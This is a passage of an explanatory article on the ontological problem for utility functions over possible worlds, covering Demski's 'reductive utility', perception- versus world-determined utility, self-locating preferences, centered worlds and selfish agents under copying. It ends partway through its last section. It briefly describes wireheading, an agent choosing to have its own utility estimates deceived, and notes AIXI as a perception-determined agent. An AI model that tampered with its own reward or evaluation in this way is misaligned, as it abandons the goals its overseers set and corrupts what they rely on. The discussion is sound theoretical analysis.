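# The ontological problem for utility functions over possible worlds

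## What does it mean to define utility over possible worlds?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a machine, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The standard account uses probabilities to represent how strongly the agent believes things and utilities to represent how much it wants them. In many versions of the theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible world, which is a complete way things could be, leaving no question of fact open. The higher the number, the more the agent wants that world to be the actual one.

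The ontological problem for utility functions is a group of difficulties with defining utility over possible worlds. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. A utility function over complete worlds seems to require an ontology that is complete and settled in advance, which real agents don't have. They are part of the world they evaluate, they revise their view of what it contains, and a complete description of it would include their own choices. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this counts against utility functions in general or only against one way of defining them.

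### Worlds, events and expected utility

Suppose Anna's friend is gravely ill in a distant hospital. Anna will receive one letter saying whether he recovered, believe it, and never learn anything more. The hospital's clerk sometimes mixes up the letters. Anna cares whether her friend recovers and, to a lesser degree, whether she believes that he did. There are four possibilities, because he may or may not recover and she may believe either.

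| World | The friend | Anna's news | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | recovers | good | 0.4 | 10 |
| w2 | recovers | bad | 0.1 | 5 |
| w3 | dies | good | 0.1 | 2 |
| w4 | dies | bad | 0.4 | 0 |

The four worlds form the sample space, the set of possibilities over which Anna distributes her probability. An event, or proposition, is something that may be true or false and can have a probability. In the standard picture, it is a set of worlds. "The friend recovers" is the set {w1, w2}, with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. "The news is good" is {w1, w3}, which also has probability 0.5. "The clerk made a mistake" is {w2, w3}.

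Utility belongs in the first instance to worlds. The expected utility of an event is an average over the worlds in it, in which each world counts in proportion to its probability given that the event is true:

EU(E) = Σ P(w | E) · U(w)

If the friend recovers, the probability of w1 is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 and that of w2 is 0.2, so the event has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. Good news comes to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. Anna's prospects as a whole, before the letter arrives, come to 4.7. Acts fit the same pattern. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes an act's expected utility the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, so that the value of studying for an exam averages over studying and passing and studying and failing. (Leonard Savage's classic version of the theory keeps acts, states of the world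 and outcomes apart as different kinds of object.)

J. Dmitri Gallow recounts in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that David Lewis built his decision theory this way in 1981, starting from a value for each possible world and extending it to every proposition by the weighted average above. It follows that if a set of propositions forms a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true at each world, then the value of any proposition is the weighted average of the values of the parts into which the partition divides it. Anna's 4.7, for example, is the equally weighted average of 9, the value of her friend's recovery, and 0.4, the value of his death. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz derives the same rule from an axiom of Richard Jeffrey's. Individual worlds do not appear in the rule, so the Jeffrey–Bolker framework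 can do without them.

Anna's four worlds are incomplete because they leave open the weather in Peru and nearly everything else. This is harmless as long as she is indifferent to what they leave open. Gallow calls outcomes "value-level" when each one settles everything the agent cares about, so that any two worlds within the same outcome have the same value.

One reason to define utility over complete worlds is that it separates what an agent wants from what it believes. The value of 9 for "the friend recovers" depends partly on what Anna wants and partly on what she believes. If she learned that the clerk never makes mistakes, it would rise to 10, and if she came to think that half of his letters are wrong, it would fall to 7.5, even though her wishes would be the same. The values she assigns to worlds (10, 5, 2 and 0) would not change, because a world leaves nothing she cares about uncertain.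 Another reason is that a world settles every question of fact, so a function over worlds can depend on any fact, including facts about strangers and about times after the agent's death.

### Reductive utility

Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, gave the name "reductive utility" to a strict form of this picture, in order to argue against it. Demski works on the theory of rational agents, and he stated the view as three tenets:

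- The sample space for a rational agent's beliefs consists, roughly speaking, of every physical configuration that the universe could have.
- A utility function from worlds to real numbers represents the agent's preferences.
- The utility function is computable.

The tenet about physical worlds resembles the reductionism that many scientifically minded people already accept. The world is made of some basic stuff, perhaps quarks or vibrating strings, and what there is to know about it is a set of statements, such as the position and momentum of each particle. Demski adds that these basic statements should be logically independent, though they may be probabilistically related, and that together they should fully determine the world. Beliefs are then ultimately beliefs about which configuration is the actual one. He borrows Thomas Nagel's phrase "view from nowhere" for this standpoint, which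 is attractive partly because the same set of facts serves every agent and every subject. An agent may also have beliefs about where in the universe it is, and for his purposes, a view that adds such facts to the physical ones is still reductive.

If utility is a function of worlds, an agent can care about things that it never observes. Demski notes that this is incompatible with standard reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to maximise a reward signal that it receives. The definition also means that nothing outside a world can affect its utility. Once an agent has all the information in a world, it cannot remain uncertain about that world's utility, so any moral facts must follow from facts about the universe.

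Together with the claim that worlds are basically physical, this means that the utility function has to identify the things the agent cares about from a physical description. A list of particle positions has no entry for "friend" or "recovered". Anna's utility function would have to locate a hospital bed among the particles, pick out the man lying in it and determine whether he is alive before it could return a 10 or a 0. Demski argues that if an agent cares about beauty and consciousness, and the universe consists of quarks, its utility function has to include a beauty-detector and a consciousness-detector.

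Demski represents a world as an infinite string of bits, each recording whether one basic statement is true or false. Utility is computable if some Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can take a world's string and any margin of error ε > 0, output a rational number within ε of that world's utility, and halt. Demski gives several reasons why this requirement might appeal. An agent has to use its utility function, and if it can only search for good options by trying them out, it must be able to evaluate what it finds. If the function is a module in the brain, the brain has to run it. It is also hard to say what it would mean for a computable agent to have uncomputable preferences. And the requirement seems to have no drawback unless there are uncomputable preferences that someone cares about representing.

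Demski does not find these reasons convincing. The requirement is also stricter than it looks, because a machine that stops has read only finitely many bits. No such machine can evaluate the simple preference in his example of a button that one may put off pressing forever.

There is some evidence that people have held reductive utility, although Demski admitted that he could not recall seeing it explicitly laid out and defended, except in conversation, and that he risked attacking a straw man. Ben Pace wrote in a review beneath Demski's post that he had read the description with dread because he held the view at the time. Demski also told a reader that remarks by another researcher, around 2019, had directly inspired the post. In the same discussion, he conceded that he had made the view somewhat more extreme than necessary, and that he had built computability into it to make several separate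 points through a single "false dichotomy".

That concession matters because one can reject some of the tenets and keep others. The idea that utility is a function of worlds has a respectable academic history. Lewis's theory starts from it, and *The Utility of Pleasure Is a Pain for Decision Theory* (1992) describes even Jeffrey's theory as one in which only complete possible worlds have basic utilities, while every larger proposition has an expected utility. Lewis's formula does not require a world to be an arrangement of particles, or a Turing machine to be able to evaluate it. The formula is therefore open to objections to complete worlds, but not to objections to beauty-detectors or computability.

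### Caring about experiences and caring about the world

According to Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, until the early twentieth century people widely understood utility as a psychological quantity, often the degree of pleasure and absence of pain. On that understanding, an outcome's utility depends only on what happens in the agent's mind.

People don't always choose what would make them happiest. David Friedman (2009), in *ambiguity of utility*, compared knowing for several months that one is about to die with not knowing. If utility is happiness, the months of foreknowledge are almost certainly worse. Yet many people, choosing in advance, would want them so that they could talk to their children and friends, complete projects and make arrangements for those they will leave behind. In his chapter on *Utility*, Schwarz argues more generally that utility should measure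 whatever the agent desires. If it measured pleasure or welfare, people would count as irrational merely for wanting something else. He considers a person whom an abusive partner has manipulated into degrading herself. The fault lies in her desires, which she may be pursuing quite efficiently, and describing them with a utility function does not imply approval of them.

The modern dispute is about two kinds of utility function. A perception-determined function depends only on what the agent perceives, while a world-determined one may depend on any fact about the world, perceived or not. *Where do selfish values come from?* (Wei Dai, 2011) compares the two and gives AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power, as an example of the perception-determined kind. A reader of the essay gave an example of the world-determined kind. He could care about the number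 of ducks in the pond near his childhood home, even though he cannot see it. He would not be trying to maximise the number of ducks he *thinks* are there, because he could do that by taking a drug that changed his beliefs.

Peter de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009) tries to refute an argument that all utility must be perception-determined. The argument is roughly that the outside world can influence a person's decisions only through her mind, so once the state of her mind is fixed, the state of the world makes no further difference to what she decides. The input to her utility function must therefore be a state of mind, and she can choose between outcomes only by comparing the experiences she anticipates. On this view, if she says she would die to save others, it is because she expects enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh the rest of her life.

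De Blanc thought this poor psychology. He doubted that a brain can register a lifetime's worth of satisfaction in a few moments, though he admitted he had no good reference for this. His main reply is that the argument for perception-determined utility confuses the mind that does the imagining with the future mind that it imagines. To calculate an expected utility, an agent imagines the futures that might follow from a plan, gives each a number, and averages the numbers by probability. This all happens in the agent's mind, but the imagined futures contain much more than the agent's own future mind. They include other people, some of whom have ice cream cones, and the agent may base its numbers on any of this. Its preferences will still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the consistency conditions under which preferences among gambles amount to maximising an expected utility.

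This shows that agents can care about the world, but not that they should. Consistency alone doesn't determine whether an agent's utility should depend on the world or on its own states of mind. One reader objected that an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips it perceives would be perfectly coherent, and that de Blanc had refuted nothing. Another replied that de Blanc was rebutting a particular argument that utility *must* depend on states of mind, which seems the right reading.

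Whether people in fact care only about their experiences is a separate question, and another comment on de Blanc's essay offers a thought experiment to test it. Your best friend is dying, and you must choose between two pills. If he swallows Pill A, he will heal, but he will release a pheromone that leaves you certain for life that he died, and you will never meet again. If you swallow Pill B, he will die, but you will always believe that he is well and living on another planet, and you will occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him.

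Pill A leads to world w2 in Anna's table, which has utility 5 for her, and Pill B leads to w3, which has utility 2, so Pill A is better by her utilities. If she cared only about the news, with utility 10 for good news and 0 for bad, Pill B would be better. Nearly everyone was expected to choose Pill A in this example, and this was taken to show that people want their friends to be well, not only to believe that they are.

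A defender of perception-determined utility could draw on another reader's suggestion that people who say they would sacrifice themselves enjoy seeing themselves that way as they say it, and when the time comes may dread losing this self-image more than death. The same could be true of someone who chooses Pill A. But the satisfaction of having chosen well would then have to outweigh a lifetime of mistaken grief, and de Blanc's doubt about how much satisfaction fits into a moment applies here too. A stronger reason for caution is that the example relies on what people expect they would choose, and such answers are easy to give when they have no consequences.

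A more persistent objection in the same discussion was that any world-determined function an agent can actually calculate is really a perception-determined one. An agent knows about the world only through its senses, if access to its own internal state counts as a kind of sensing, so it must reconstruct the world from its perceptions before it can apply a world-determined function.

The premise is true, but two agents with the same perceptions can still evaluate their options differently. *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* (JGWeissman, 2010) describes an agent with a procedure for calculating the utility of the universe from its current knowledge. One option leads to a state worth u_TA, but deceives the agent into believing afterwards that the state is worth u_FA. Another leads to a state that really is worth u_B, where u_TA < u_B < u_FA. If the agent maximises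 the result it expects its procedure to return later, it will choose to be deceived, a failure known as wireheading. If it uses its procedure now to evaluate what each option will bring about, it will choose the honest option. Both versions of the agent rely on the same information when they choose.

Some mathematics supports the objection. For any world-determined function U, we can assign each complete history of perceptions, h, the expected utility of the world given h: U*(h) = Σ P(w | h) · U(w). For an agent with fixed probabilities, averaging U* over histories gives the same result as averaging U over worlds. In Anna's case, before the pills are introduced, good news has a utility of 8.4 and bad news has a utility of 1, so an equal mixture of the two has a utility of 4.7, as before. Her choices alone would not reveal whether she was using U or U*.

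But 8.4 and 1 depend partly on how reliable Anna thinks the clerk is, so they do not simply measure how pleasant the letters are to read. If he became infallible, they would change to 10 and 0. To give the right answer about the pills, U* would also have to take account of the moment when she swallowed Pill B, which she will later know nothing about. A function over perceptions can reproduce the choices of someone who cares about her friend, but it does so by drawing on her views about the world beyond her perceptions.

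So an agent can coherently have preferences about the world itself, but Anna's table makes this look easier than it is. First, the table identifies her by name. A purely physical description of the universe does not say which of the people in it is "me", and if it contained two people exactly alike, one of them would still have reason to wonder which she was and what was going to happen to *her*. The table also depends on a fixed understanding of what friends, letters and recoveries are. People have changed their minds more than once about what the world consists of, and a utility function defined in the old terms has no obvious value for a world described in the new ones. Finally, Anna only waits in the table. Once she has a decision to make, a complete world includes that decision, and she must reason about such worlds with a mind that is a small part of one of them.

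## Can a complete description of a world express what an agent wants for itself?

Imagine two women who are exact duplicates, down to their memories and current thoughts. They are in identical windowless rooms, and neither has seen the number on the outside of her door. At noon, a machine will heat room 1 and cool room 2. Both women know this and every other fact about their world. Each hopes she is in room 1.

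This hope is a self-locating preference, which is a preference about which individual one is, or about what happens to oneself as such. To see why a utility function over possible worlds cannot represent it, call the women's world W. Let a be the position of the woman in room 1, and let b be the position of the woman in room 2. The argument has three steps:

1. Each woman prefers being in position a to being in position b.
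2. Both positions are in the same world, W.
3. A function U of worlds can give a position only the number of the world that contains it. To represent the preference, U(W) would therefore have to be greater than U(W).

A function of worlds assigns W only one number, and no number is greater than itself, so no such function represents the preference. A more detailed description of W would not help, because W already includes every detail about both rooms.

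The argument does not show that everyone must have preferences like this. A woman who cared only about how many people were warm would be indifferent between a and b, and a function of worlds could represent her preferences. But if it is rational to care which position is one's own, some rational agents have preferences that no function of worlds can represent.

### When a description is enough

A woman who knows that she is in room 1 could say what she wants without using the word "I". She could say that she wants the person in room 1 to be warm.

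Let V be a world just like W except that the machine heats room 2 and cools room 1, and suppose being warm is worth 10 to each woman and being cold is worth 0. One of them opens her door and sees the number 1. She can then use a function U₁, which assigns 10 to W and 0 to V. Her duplicate sees the number 2 and can use U₂, which assigns 0 to W and 10 to V. Suppose each woman also has a switch that would swap the heating and cooling, and using it subtracts 1 from her total. The woman in room 1 will leave her switch alone, because using it would take her from 10 to −1. The woman in room 2 will use hers, because it would take her from 0 to 9. Each woman therefore makes the choice that suits her by following a function of worlds.

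Before they open their doors, however, neither woman knows whether U₁ or U₂ is the right function for her. U₁ assigns W a value of 10 and U₂ assigns it 0, so a woman who thinks she is equally likely to be in either room should value W at 5. She could do this by averaging the two functions, which also gives V a value of 5. But when she saw the number 1, she would have to raise W to 10 and lower V to 0, even though her wishes had not changed and she had learned nothing about which world was actual. Anna's values for worlds, by contrast, did not depend on what she learned.

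The description "the woman who will be warm" also fails to express what each woman wants. Each wants to be that woman, but it is already true in W that the woman who will be warm will be warm, and neither can take any comfort from it. Names don't help either. *Selfless Desires* (Nolan 2005) describes two amnesiacs, D and E, who wake up in hospital wards that look exactly alike. Both hear that D has hours of painful surgery ahead and that E will probably recover smoothly. Each may wish not to be D. This is different from the wish that D not be D, which nothing could satisfy, and from the wish that E not be D, which is trivially satisfied.

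A description can therefore express what someone wants for herself only if she already believes that she is the person it describes. In ordinary life, people nearly always have a description that they believe fits only them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) points out that this is why arguments from ignorance rely on strange examples, with duplicates, amnesiacs and mirror-image universes. Our intuitions about such examples may be unreliable, but some of the arguments that led philosophers to take self-location seriously are about more familiar situations.

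### The cat, the shopper and the gods

W. V. Quine discussed a version of the problem in "Propositional Objects" (1968). A dog is chasing a cat, and the cat wants to get onto a roof. If desires and fears are sets of worlds, the cat's desire should be the set of worlds in which the cat is on the roof, and its fear should be the set in which the dog has caught it. But a world might contain two such cats, one on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws, and it is hard to say whether the cat wants or fears this world. Quine's solution was to mark a point in each world by its coordinates in space and time. The cat then wants there to be a cat on a roof at the marked point. Because the example is about desire and fear, it applies directly to utility.

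John Perry's "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" (1979) concerns beliefs expressed with indexicals, which are words such as "I", "here" or "now" whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". No name or description can replace "I" in this explanation of why he stopped. He could have believed that John Perry was making a mess without realising that he was John Perry, and the other customers could have believed it without rearranging anything in their own carts.

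Perry also gives an example that does not depend on ignorance, in which a bear attacks one of two hikers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls John and David. Both believe that the bear is attacking John, but John curls up in a ball while David runs for help. They agree on all the relevant facts about the world, so they must act differently because of what each believes about himself.

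There are similar examples for desire. Suppose that A wants to lead and B wants to follow. Both favour the worlds in which A leads and B follows, so they could have the same utility function over worlds even though they want different things. A defender of utility over worlds could attribute the difference to their beliefs. Each knows which of the two he is, so the same function will make A step forward and B hold back. That is true as long as neither is mistaken about who he is. But if A discovered that he was really B, he would still want to lead, so he would now prefer the worlds in which B leads. The function he shared with B would instead favour the worlds in which he follows.

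*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis 1979) describes two gods who know exactly which possible world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If a proposition is a set of worlds, the gods already know every true proposition, so their ignorance of which god they are is not ignorance of a proposition.

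Some philosophers, called haecceitists, think two worlds can be exactly alike except for which individual is which. They would answer that there is a second world just like the first except that the gods have traded places. The god on the tallest mountain might then be unsure which of the two worlds he inhabits. If haecceitists were right, this would also undermine step 2 of the duplicates argument, because a and b would belong to different worlds and a utility function could give them different numbers.

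Lewis replied that this does not remove the gods' ignorance. Even if a god knows that his world is not the one in which the two have traded places, he could, for all he knows, be living on either of the two mountains in his own world. The same is true of the duplicates. If their names are Ada and Bea, both can know that Ada is in room 1, and each can still wonder whether she is Ada.

Lewis extended the example from knowledge to desire by replacing the gods' ignorance with indifference. Suppose that the gods look over their whole world and find it very good. They want to inhabit that world and no other, so they are not indifferent about any proposition. But neither cares much which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire, but there would be no further proposition for him to want to be true. His utility function over worlds would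 be the same before and after.

Preferences about who to be within a world have a place in a theory of choice, even though neither god can do anything about which god he is. Lewis also discusses Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac whom Perry imagined lost in the Stanford library. Lingens wants to find his way out. In some possible worlds, several people who fit everything Lingens knows about himself are lost in libraries, and only some of them escape. Lingens wants to inhabit such a world as one of those who escape. This desire can guide what he does, just as the women's preferences guided what they did with their switches.

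People can also have preferences about where they are in time. Lewis knew that by the following Wednesday evening he would have finished the year's work on graduate admissions, and that he would sit by the fire and think "Thank goodness that's over!" He would be pleased that the work was now in the past, not that it took place on particular dates, because he had known the dates beforehand.

### Utility on centered worlds

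These examples suggest keeping the worlds and adding a marker to each. A centered world is a possible world with one individual marked as "me" and one time marked as "now", like a map with a "you are here" arrow. Dilip Ninan, in *Self-Location and Other-Location*, writes a centered world as a triple (w, t, x), in which x is an individual who exists at time t in world w. A centered proposition is a set of these triples. For example, "I am in a warm room" is the set of triples in which x is in a warm room at t in w. If I believe it, my belief is true exactly when the set contains the triple of my world, the present time and me. So the same proposition can be true for one of the women and false for the other.

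A centered utility function u assigns a number to each triple. In the example, u(W, noon, the woman in room 1) = 10 and u(W, noon, the woman in room 2) = 0. The triples differ, so they can have different values, and this removes the contradiction in step 3 of the duplicates argument.

Expected utility works as before, except that the probabilities apply to sets of centered worlds:

EU(E) = Σ P(c | E) · u(c)

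Here c ranges over centered worlds. To see how this handles uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about one's place in it together, suppose that the machine begins by tossing a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine will heat room 1 and cool room 2, as in W. If it lands tails, it will heat both rooms. Call the second world X. One of the women, who knows neither the result of the toss nor her room number, might have the following probabilities and utilities:

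| World | Her room | What happens to her | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (heads) | 1 | warm | 0.25 | 10 |
| W (heads) | 2 | cold | 0.25 | 0 |
| X (tails) | 1 | warm | 0.25 | 10 |
| X (tails) | 2 | warm | 0.25 | 10 |

Her prospects are worth 7.5. If she learns that the coin landed heads, they fall to 5. If she learns that she is in room 2, they also fall to 5, and if she learns that she is in room 1, they rise to 10. News about her own position can change the value of her prospects, as news about the world can, but neither changes the four utilities in the last column.

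We could turn u into a function of worlds by averaging over the positions in each one. For the woman who doesn't know her room number, W would have a value of 5 and X a value of 10, and her prospects would still be worth 7.5. But W's value of 5, like the values of Anna's letters, depends partly on beliefs, so it will change when the woman sees the number on her door.

Utility functions over centered worlds can express everything that utility functions over worlds can. Any function U of worlds corresponds to a centered function that ignores the center, with u(w, t, x) = U(w) for every t and x. A person who cares only about the total number of warm people has such a function. A function of worlds is adequate exactly when, within each world, the agent's centered utility is the same at every position.

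The table does assume that the two positions within a world are equally likely. Silvia Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, finds that the ordinary theory of probability applies to sets of centered worlds without technical changes, but she rejects the principle of indifference that most writers use to divide probability equally between positions. There is also a difficulty about how these probabilities should change. If I am certain that it is eleven o'clock, I will have to give up this certainty an hour later, but the standard rule for learning from evidence never reduces a certainty. Milano thinks that a natural extension of the rule can deal with this. These are problems for a theory of belief, and they would arise even for someone with no selfish preferences. (Selfish preferences have a problem of their own when people can copy themselves or make commitments in advance.)

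The duplicates argument has only modest consequences for the view Demski targets, because *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* still counts a view as reductive if it adds facts about one's own location. The argument defeats only a stricter version, in which the utility function takes bare physical configurations as inputs. Someone who accepted centered worlds could still hold that everything apart from the center is physical and that the function must be computable. The center would specify which person is the agent, but not whether that person was warm.

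### What is a center?

So far, the center has been an individual and a time. Shen-yi Liao's *What Are Centered Worlds?* (2012) argues that neither this definition nor Quine's can handle every case.

Quine's centers are points in space and time. Liao imagines that while Perry was following the sugar, a conscious ghost was in exactly the same place. Perry was the messy shopper and the ghost wasn't, but they had the same center, so Perry's belief "I am the messy shopper" could not be true of one and false of the other. Lewis had noticed the difficulty in a parenthetical remark about two cats in the same place.

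Defining a center as a person and a time avoids the problem with the ghost, but time travel raises another. Suppose an older Perry has travelled back to the same moment and is standing elsewhere. Young Perry is making a mess and old Perry isn't, though they are the same person at the same time.

This matters for utility because the original argument can be repeated against centered worlds, which were supposed to answer it. Suppose a woman travels back in time and sits in room 2 at noon while her younger self is in room 1. One is warm and the other is cold, but the triple (w, t, x) is the same for both, so u must give both the same number.

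One could measure time by the traveller's own life, so that the older woman is at a later time. Liao's counterexample is a person alone in an unchanging universe who feels the same pain for ever, with nothing to mark one stage of her life as later than another. One could also combine the two definitions and specify a person, a place and a time, but a ghost that travelled back in time could occupy the same place as its younger self. Liao concludes that we can construct a counterexample to any definition of centers that leaves out some feature, by imagining two individuals who differ only in that feature.

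Liao sees two ways out. The first is to define a center by a complete list of an individual's features, leaving no further way for two individuals to differ. But on Lewis's view, a property is a set of possible individuals, so it would be circular to use properties to specify which possible individuals there are. The second is to treat centers as basic and leave them undefined. Liao prefers this option, though it may seem uninformative, and suspects that Lewis did too. If learning who you are is different from learning which features someone has, we should not expect a list of features to define a center.

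I think these cases are too exotic to matter for most uses of the theory. For the two women, the room numbers are enough to distinguish the positions. But if centers are basic, no one could work out which individual is the agent from a physical description alone. Anyone who hopes to calculate utility from such a description would have to add that information separately.

### Worlds without the agent

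Lewis believed that all desires are about oneself. If I want there to be no avoidable misery, then on his account I want to live in a world without it. He compared the "saintly crusader" who wants this to a snob who wants to live in a better part of town, since both want to be in a nicer place.

Nolan objects that people have many desires about worlds in which they do not exist. He would much prefer a world in which his parents were happy together but unable to have children to one in which kidnappers tortured them to death six months before he would have been conceived, though he exists in neither. Many people would also want the Axis to have lost the Second World War even if it meant they would never have been born. Lewis's account turns the desire that terrible things not happen into a desire not to be around when they do. Nolan calls the second desire "cosmic squeamishness" and thinks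 someone could have either desire without the other.

The objection applies directly to centered utility. The function u assigns a number to a triple only if the marked individual exists in the triple's world. For a world without Nolan, u can still assign numbers to other people's positions, but these numbers measure how much he would want to be one of those people, not how much he wants that world to exist without him.

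Nolan also considers someone he calls Sadsack, who wants most of all never to have existed. None of Sadsack's favourite worlds contains a position for him.

A defender of Lewis could reply that this makes no difference in practice, because people making decisions know that they exist and so never have to compare worlds in which they don't. Nolan accepts that Lewis's account is good enough for many purposes, but he gives several reasons for wanting more. We want to understand what people value as well as predict what they will choose. Preferences about worlds without us can also show up in regret, in resentment towards one's parents, or in reactions to stories. People with confused beliefs may even act on such preferences. Sadsack, for example, might pay a charlatan who claimed to have a time machine that could erase him from history.

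The simplest repair is to extend the utility function to worlds in which nobody is marked. Nolan could then rank the two worlds in which his parents never had him, and still distinguish between positions in the worlds that contain him. The function would also need probabilities, and Nolan notes a complication in Jeffrey's decision theory, where a proposition with zero probability has no defined desirability. If I am certain that I exist, the desirability of my never having existed would be undefined. He thinks a minor amendment would fix this, such as allowing probabilities conditional on events of probability zero.

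Jason Turner's *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (2009) offers a more systematic repair. Sadsack cannot be inside a world and have the property of not existing there, but we can look at a world from outside and see that it fits his wish. Turner suggests that the object of a desire is a rule that takes a person and returns a proposition. The rule for "I do not exist" takes Sadsack and returns the proposition that Sadsack does not exist, which is true of many worlds. The rule for "there is world peace" returns the same proposition for everyone, and that proposition can also be true of worlds that do not contain the person who wants peace.

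The same idea works for utility. A self-locating preference can be a rule that gives each person a utility function over all worlds, including worlds without that person, instead of giving a number to each position. In the example of the two women, the rule gives U₁ to the woman in room 1 and U₂ to the woman in room 2. They share the rule, but neither knows which function it gives her.

So Nolan's objection succeeds against the claim that every desire is about oneself, but it does not show that utility functions that take only worlds as inputs are adequate, because his own example of D and E depends on a preference that such functions cannot represent.

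### Are self-locating attitudes special?

Some philosophers doubt that self-locating attitudes raise any special problem. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) and Ofra Magidor's "The Myth of the De Se" (2015) both argue that these attitudes give us no reason to change our general theory of belief and desire. Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, explains the doubt with an example that Perry and Lewis used. Heimson is a madman who believes that he is David Hume. Heimson is not Hume in any possible world, so if beliefs are sets of worlds, his belief seems to be the empty set. But Heimson's wife might also believe that Heimson is Hume, and her belief raises the same difficulty even though it is not about herself.

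A sceptic can say something similar about Perry in the supermarket. People often fail to realise that they are thinking about one thing in two ways. Someone may believe that Hesperus is bright and doubt that Phosphorus is, without knowing that both are the planet Venus. Perhaps Perry's failure to recognise himself is just another mistake of this kind, with the same explanation.

Ninan agrees with the sceptics that many of the standard examples do not prove what they were meant to prove. But he thinks there is a distinctive problem, because philosophers have expected the content of a belief both to help explain what a person does and to show when people agree. The example of the hikers shows why it is hard for content to do both. John and David agree that the bear is attacking John, but they act differently. If each believed "I am the one the bear is attacking", they would act alike but disagree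 about whom it was attacking.

Cappelen and Dever go further and deny that there are any irreducibly self-locating attitudes. Ninan responds by avoiding a definition of these attitudes that relies on a disputed theory. We can instead point to examples, such as the belief that Heimson would express by saying "I am David Hume", and ask what the best account of them is. Cappelen and Dever also argue that agents can act without self-locating attitudes. That may be true, but it is compatible with the duplicates argument, which requires only one rational agent who cares which position is hers.

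Even if the sceptics are right that self-location is an instance of a more general problem, that problem still affects utility functions over worlds. Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet in every world, so a set of worlds cannot capture the difference between the two ways of thinking about it either. The sceptics' argument would be a reason to look for a different remedy, perhaps one like Perry's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Perry kept ordinary propositions as the things people believe but distinguished them from the mental states by which people come to believe them. Two people whose trousers are on fire can be in the same mental state, which each would express by saying "my pants are on fire", while believing different propositions, one about each of them.

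On a view like Perry's, both women are in the state of wanting to be warm. For the woman in room 1, the object of this desire is that she, the woman in room 1, be warm, and her utility function is U₁. For her duplicate, it is U₂. Each function takes only worlds as inputs, so it may look as though utility over worlds has survived. But the women still have to decide what to do before they know their room numbers, and each must then average over the functions that might be hers:

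P(I am in room 1) · U₁(W) + P(I am in room 2) · U₂(W) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

This is the same calculation as with centered worlds, but the uncertainty is described differently. On Lewis's account, each woman knows her utility function but is unsure of her position, whereas on Perry's she is unsure which utility function she has. On either account, she can know everything about W and still not know how good it is for her.

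## Do self-concerned preferences stay consistent under copying and new information?

When one of the women in identical rooms saw the number on her door, she changed the value she gave to her world. This did no harm, because her switch affected only her own room. But if one woman's choice could affect the other, what each wanted before opening her door might conflict with what she wanted afterwards.

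### The copying case

The discussion of Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* contains a simple example. Suppose Carla is an egoist and a machine is about to copy her. Afterwards, one of the two resulting women will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other.

Carla expects to be one of the two women but has no idea which, so she gives each possibility a probability of 0.5.

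| Choice | Chooser gets | Other woman gets | Value to Carla beforehand | Value to the chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Give | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Beforehand, giving is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 to Carla, and keeping is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so she wants the chooser to give. But the chooser will know that the 2 units would go to somebody else, so she will keep the 1 unit.

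Carla's utility function over centered worlds is the same throughout. Only her probabilities have changed, as they do whenever anyone learns anything. Ordinary learning doesn't cause this kind of conflict. Suppose Anna decides, before her letter arrives, what to do if the news is good. She needs to consider only the worlds in which the news is good, and she will consider the same worlds after reading good news, so she will still want to carry out her plan. But when Carla plans what the chooser should do, she counts the pleasure of both women, because she might be either. The chooser counts only her own, because she knows that the other woman's pleasure, though just as real as Carla expected, would not be hers.

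The example assumes that Carla cares equally about both women beforehand. She might instead identify with her original body and regard the copy as a stranger. In that case, if the original is going to choose, Carla will want her to keep, and she will. If the copy is going to choose, Carla will want her to give, but the copy will keep. This is just a conflict between two people with different interests.

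An agent is reflectively consistent if it can examine its own way of making decisions without wanting to replace it. Carla is not reflectively consistent, because she would like to turn herself into someone whose copies would give.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

Dai wanted to know how one would program an agent to be selfish, in the hope that the answer would help to explain human selfishness. He considered three designs:

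- **Utility over perceptions.** The agent cares only about what it perceives, like the theoretical agent AIXI.
- **A fixed description.** The agent has an unchanging utility function over worlds. Its designer writes a detailed description of the agent into this function, so that the agent cares about whoever fits the description.
- **Narrowing concern.** The agent has a utility function over worlds that changes as it learns. It begins by caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

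Dai objects that the fixed description cannot explain human selfishness, because people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. One reader replied that a brain needs only a way of pointing to itself, like a number that gives a position in a computer's files. The number would pick out different data on another computer, but it works as well as a description as long as it stays on the same machine.

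This plausibly explains how a person could be selfish without knowing much about herself, but it loses the advantage of a fixed description. If Carla's brain contains a description that fits only the original, both copies will care about the original and agree about what the chooser should do. If it contains a pointer instead, each copy's pointer will refer to a different woman, and the copies will disagree.

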